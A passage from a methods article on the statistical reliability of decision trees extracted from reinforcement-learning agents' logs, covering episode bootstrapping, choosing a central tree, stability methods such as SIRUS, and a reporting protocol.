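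An investigator who has only a log cannot select a tree by return, but can select one by fidelity in held-out episodes. The same bias applies, though it is usually smaller because every tree is scored on the same episodes, with the same easy and hard moments. If the trees' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.75, the winner's expected lead falls by half, to 0.77 standard deviations. As when choosing a tree's depth, the investigator can correct for the bias by scoring the winner on a final set of unused episodes.

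### What the "±" measures

Readers cannot judge how much seeds matter unless a paper defines its "±" figures. According to a footnote in their 2022 study, Engelhardt and colleagues calculated the standard deviation across the 100 episodes in each repetition, then averaged the five results. Their "±" figure therefore measures how much one tree's return varies between episodes, not how much the average return changes between seeds.

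For example, the study reports −105.29 ± 6.11 for the CART tree on MountainCar. Five repetitions that averaged −95, −100, −105, −110 and −115 could produce almost the same entry as five that all averaged −105. In the first case, the standard deviation between repetitions would be 7.9, and the 95% interval for the mean would run from about −115 to −95, which includes the −110 threshold. The published figures don't show how much the repetitions varied. The CART result for CartPole is an exception, because an average of 200 is possible only if every episode in every repetition reached the maximum.

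The 2023 study is more informative. Its graphs show the mean and standard deviation across ten repetitions with different seeds. Multiplying that standard deviation by 0.72 gives the half-width of a 95% interval for the mean. But the researchers selected one successful agent for each task, so k is 1 in the variance formula, and the ten repetitions do not show how the results would vary between agents. The study supports claims about the trees for seven particular agents, but provides weaker evidence about how easily another agent trained on the same task would yield a small tree.

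### Resampling a single log

An investigator with one log and no agent can still find out which rules depend on a few episodes. The episode bootstrap described earlier takes four steps:

1. Resample whole episodes from the log, with replacement.
2. Fit a tree to the resampled log with the same settings as the original tree, using a new fitting seed.
3. Record the tree's rules, and measure its fidelity in the episodes that the draw left out.
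4. Repeat a few hundred times and count how often each rule appears.

Resampling must keep episodes whole. If the investigator drew individual rows, almost every resampled log would contain part of every episode, and the trees would look far more stable than they are. Even with whole episodes, sampling with replacement can repeat an episode, and three copies can satisfy a minimum leaf size that one copy could not. Drawing half the episodes without replacement avoids this but leaves less data for each tree.

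The invented results below show what 200 resamples might reveal about a pole-balancing agent.

| Finding | Share of trees |
|---|---|
| The first test is on angular velocity | 61% |
| The first test is on the angle | 39% |
| A fast turn to the left leads to a push left | 98% |
| A strong lean left with a fast turn right leads to a push left | 34% |

The investigator can report the rule about fast left turns with some confidence. The order of the first two tests is close to arbitrary. The last rule is probably based on a few episodes, so the investigator should look at those episodes before reporting the rule.

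More resamples make these percentages more precise without adding any evidence about the agent. With 200 resamples, a share of 61% has a sampling error of about 3.4 points, and with 1,000 the error is about 1.5 points. The formula 0.05^(1/n) does not apply, because all the resamples come from the same original episodes. A rule that appears in the trees from all 1,000 resamples could still be missing from a tree fitted to a new log.

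### Choosing the tree to print

The resampling produces hundreds of trees, but a reader wants one. A sensible choice is the most central tree, the one that agrees most with the others on a fixed set of states. The following example uses four trees.

| Tree | Agreement with A | Agreement with B | Agreement with C | Agreement with D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 96% | 94% | 80% | 90.0% |
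| B | 96% | – | 97% | 82% | 91.7% |
| C | 94% | 97% | – | 79% | 90.0% |
| D | 80% | 82% | 79% | – | 80.3% |

Tree B is the most central. Tree D might have the highest fidelity on one set of test episodes, but its rules would be a poor guide to the rules extracted from another log.

The investigator should include the tree fitted to the full log among the candidates, because every resampled tree lacks some of the episodes. Excluding trees whose fidelity is clearly below the best also helps, since trees can agree with one another and still describe the agent badly. If the trees form two groups, such as one that relies on the angle and one that relies on angular velocity, the most central tree represents only the larger group, so it is more honest to report one tree from each.

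A paper making a claim about a method can't use a single tree to represent all the agents. It can print the most central tree as an illustration and publish the rest as data. Printing the tree with the highest return would show readers the method's luckiest result rather than the result they should expect.

### Methods that aim for stability

Other methods are designed to produce stable rules. SIRUS (Stable and Interpretable RUle Set), by Bénard and colleagues (2021), grows many shallow trees on resampled data and keeps the rules that appear most often. It allows thresholds only at a few fixed quantiles of each feature, such as every tenth percentile, so that different trees can produce exactly the same rule rather than versions with slightly different thresholds.

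SIRUS produces a set of rules instead of a tree. Several rules can apply to one state, and SIRUS averages their outputs, so a reader cannot follow one path to find out why the agent acted. Its coarse thresholds also suit an agent's log poorly, because most rows come from a few common situations. If near-falls make up 1% of the rows, the outermost threshold on each feature still cuts off 10% of all rows, so a rule for near-falls alone may be impossible. Garrido-Merchán had a related problem with his rule lists, which also place thresholds at quantiles. Their CartPole return dipped when he divided each variable into four intervals and recovered with finer divisions. He attributes the dip to thresholds that fell in especially bad places. An investigator who applies SIRUS to a log should also resample whole episodes instead of rows.

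*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) describes a method for selecting a single tree. The method measures the distance between two trees by how closely their paths match. It fits one group of trees to part of the data and another to all of it, then measures how far each tree in the second group is from the first group. The user chooses among the trees with the best combinations of stability and accuracy. The chosen tree is as readable as any CART tree of the same size, but the user has to fit many trees and may have to accept lower fidelity to gain stability. Because the distance compares the trees' structure, two trees that choose the same actions using different tests can also be far apart.

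Neither method was designed for agents' logs. Choosing the most central tree from an episode bootstrap is simpler and needs only ordinary CART, so it is a reasonable first step. SIRUS is worth trying if no single tree is stable but some individual rules keep appearing.

### A reporting protocol

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) considers documenting seeds, settings and data preparation essential to progress in reinforcement learning. But listing the seeds does not guarantee that someone else can reproduce an agent. When Agarwal and colleagues trained 100 agents twice with the same seeds, the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, because some calculations on graphics processors are not repeatable. Saving the trained agent and its log is safer than relying on seeds. Repeating a result with the same seed also does not show what other seeds would give.

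A report of extracted rules should therefore do the following:

1. State whether the claim concerns one agent or a method, and fix the number of runs before starting.
2. Give the number of agents, logs per agent and fits per log, with the seeds for each, and keep the agents and logs.
3. Say how many trees competed, how the researcher chose the winner, and how it scored on episodes that played no part in the choice.
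4. List the score for every agent, or give the standard deviation between agents and an interval for the mean, and define every "±".
5. Give the frequency of each important rule, what counted as the same rule, and whether the runs were new agents, new logs or resamples of one log.
6. Print the most central tree with its fidelity and its average agreement with the others, and add a second tree if they fall into two groups.
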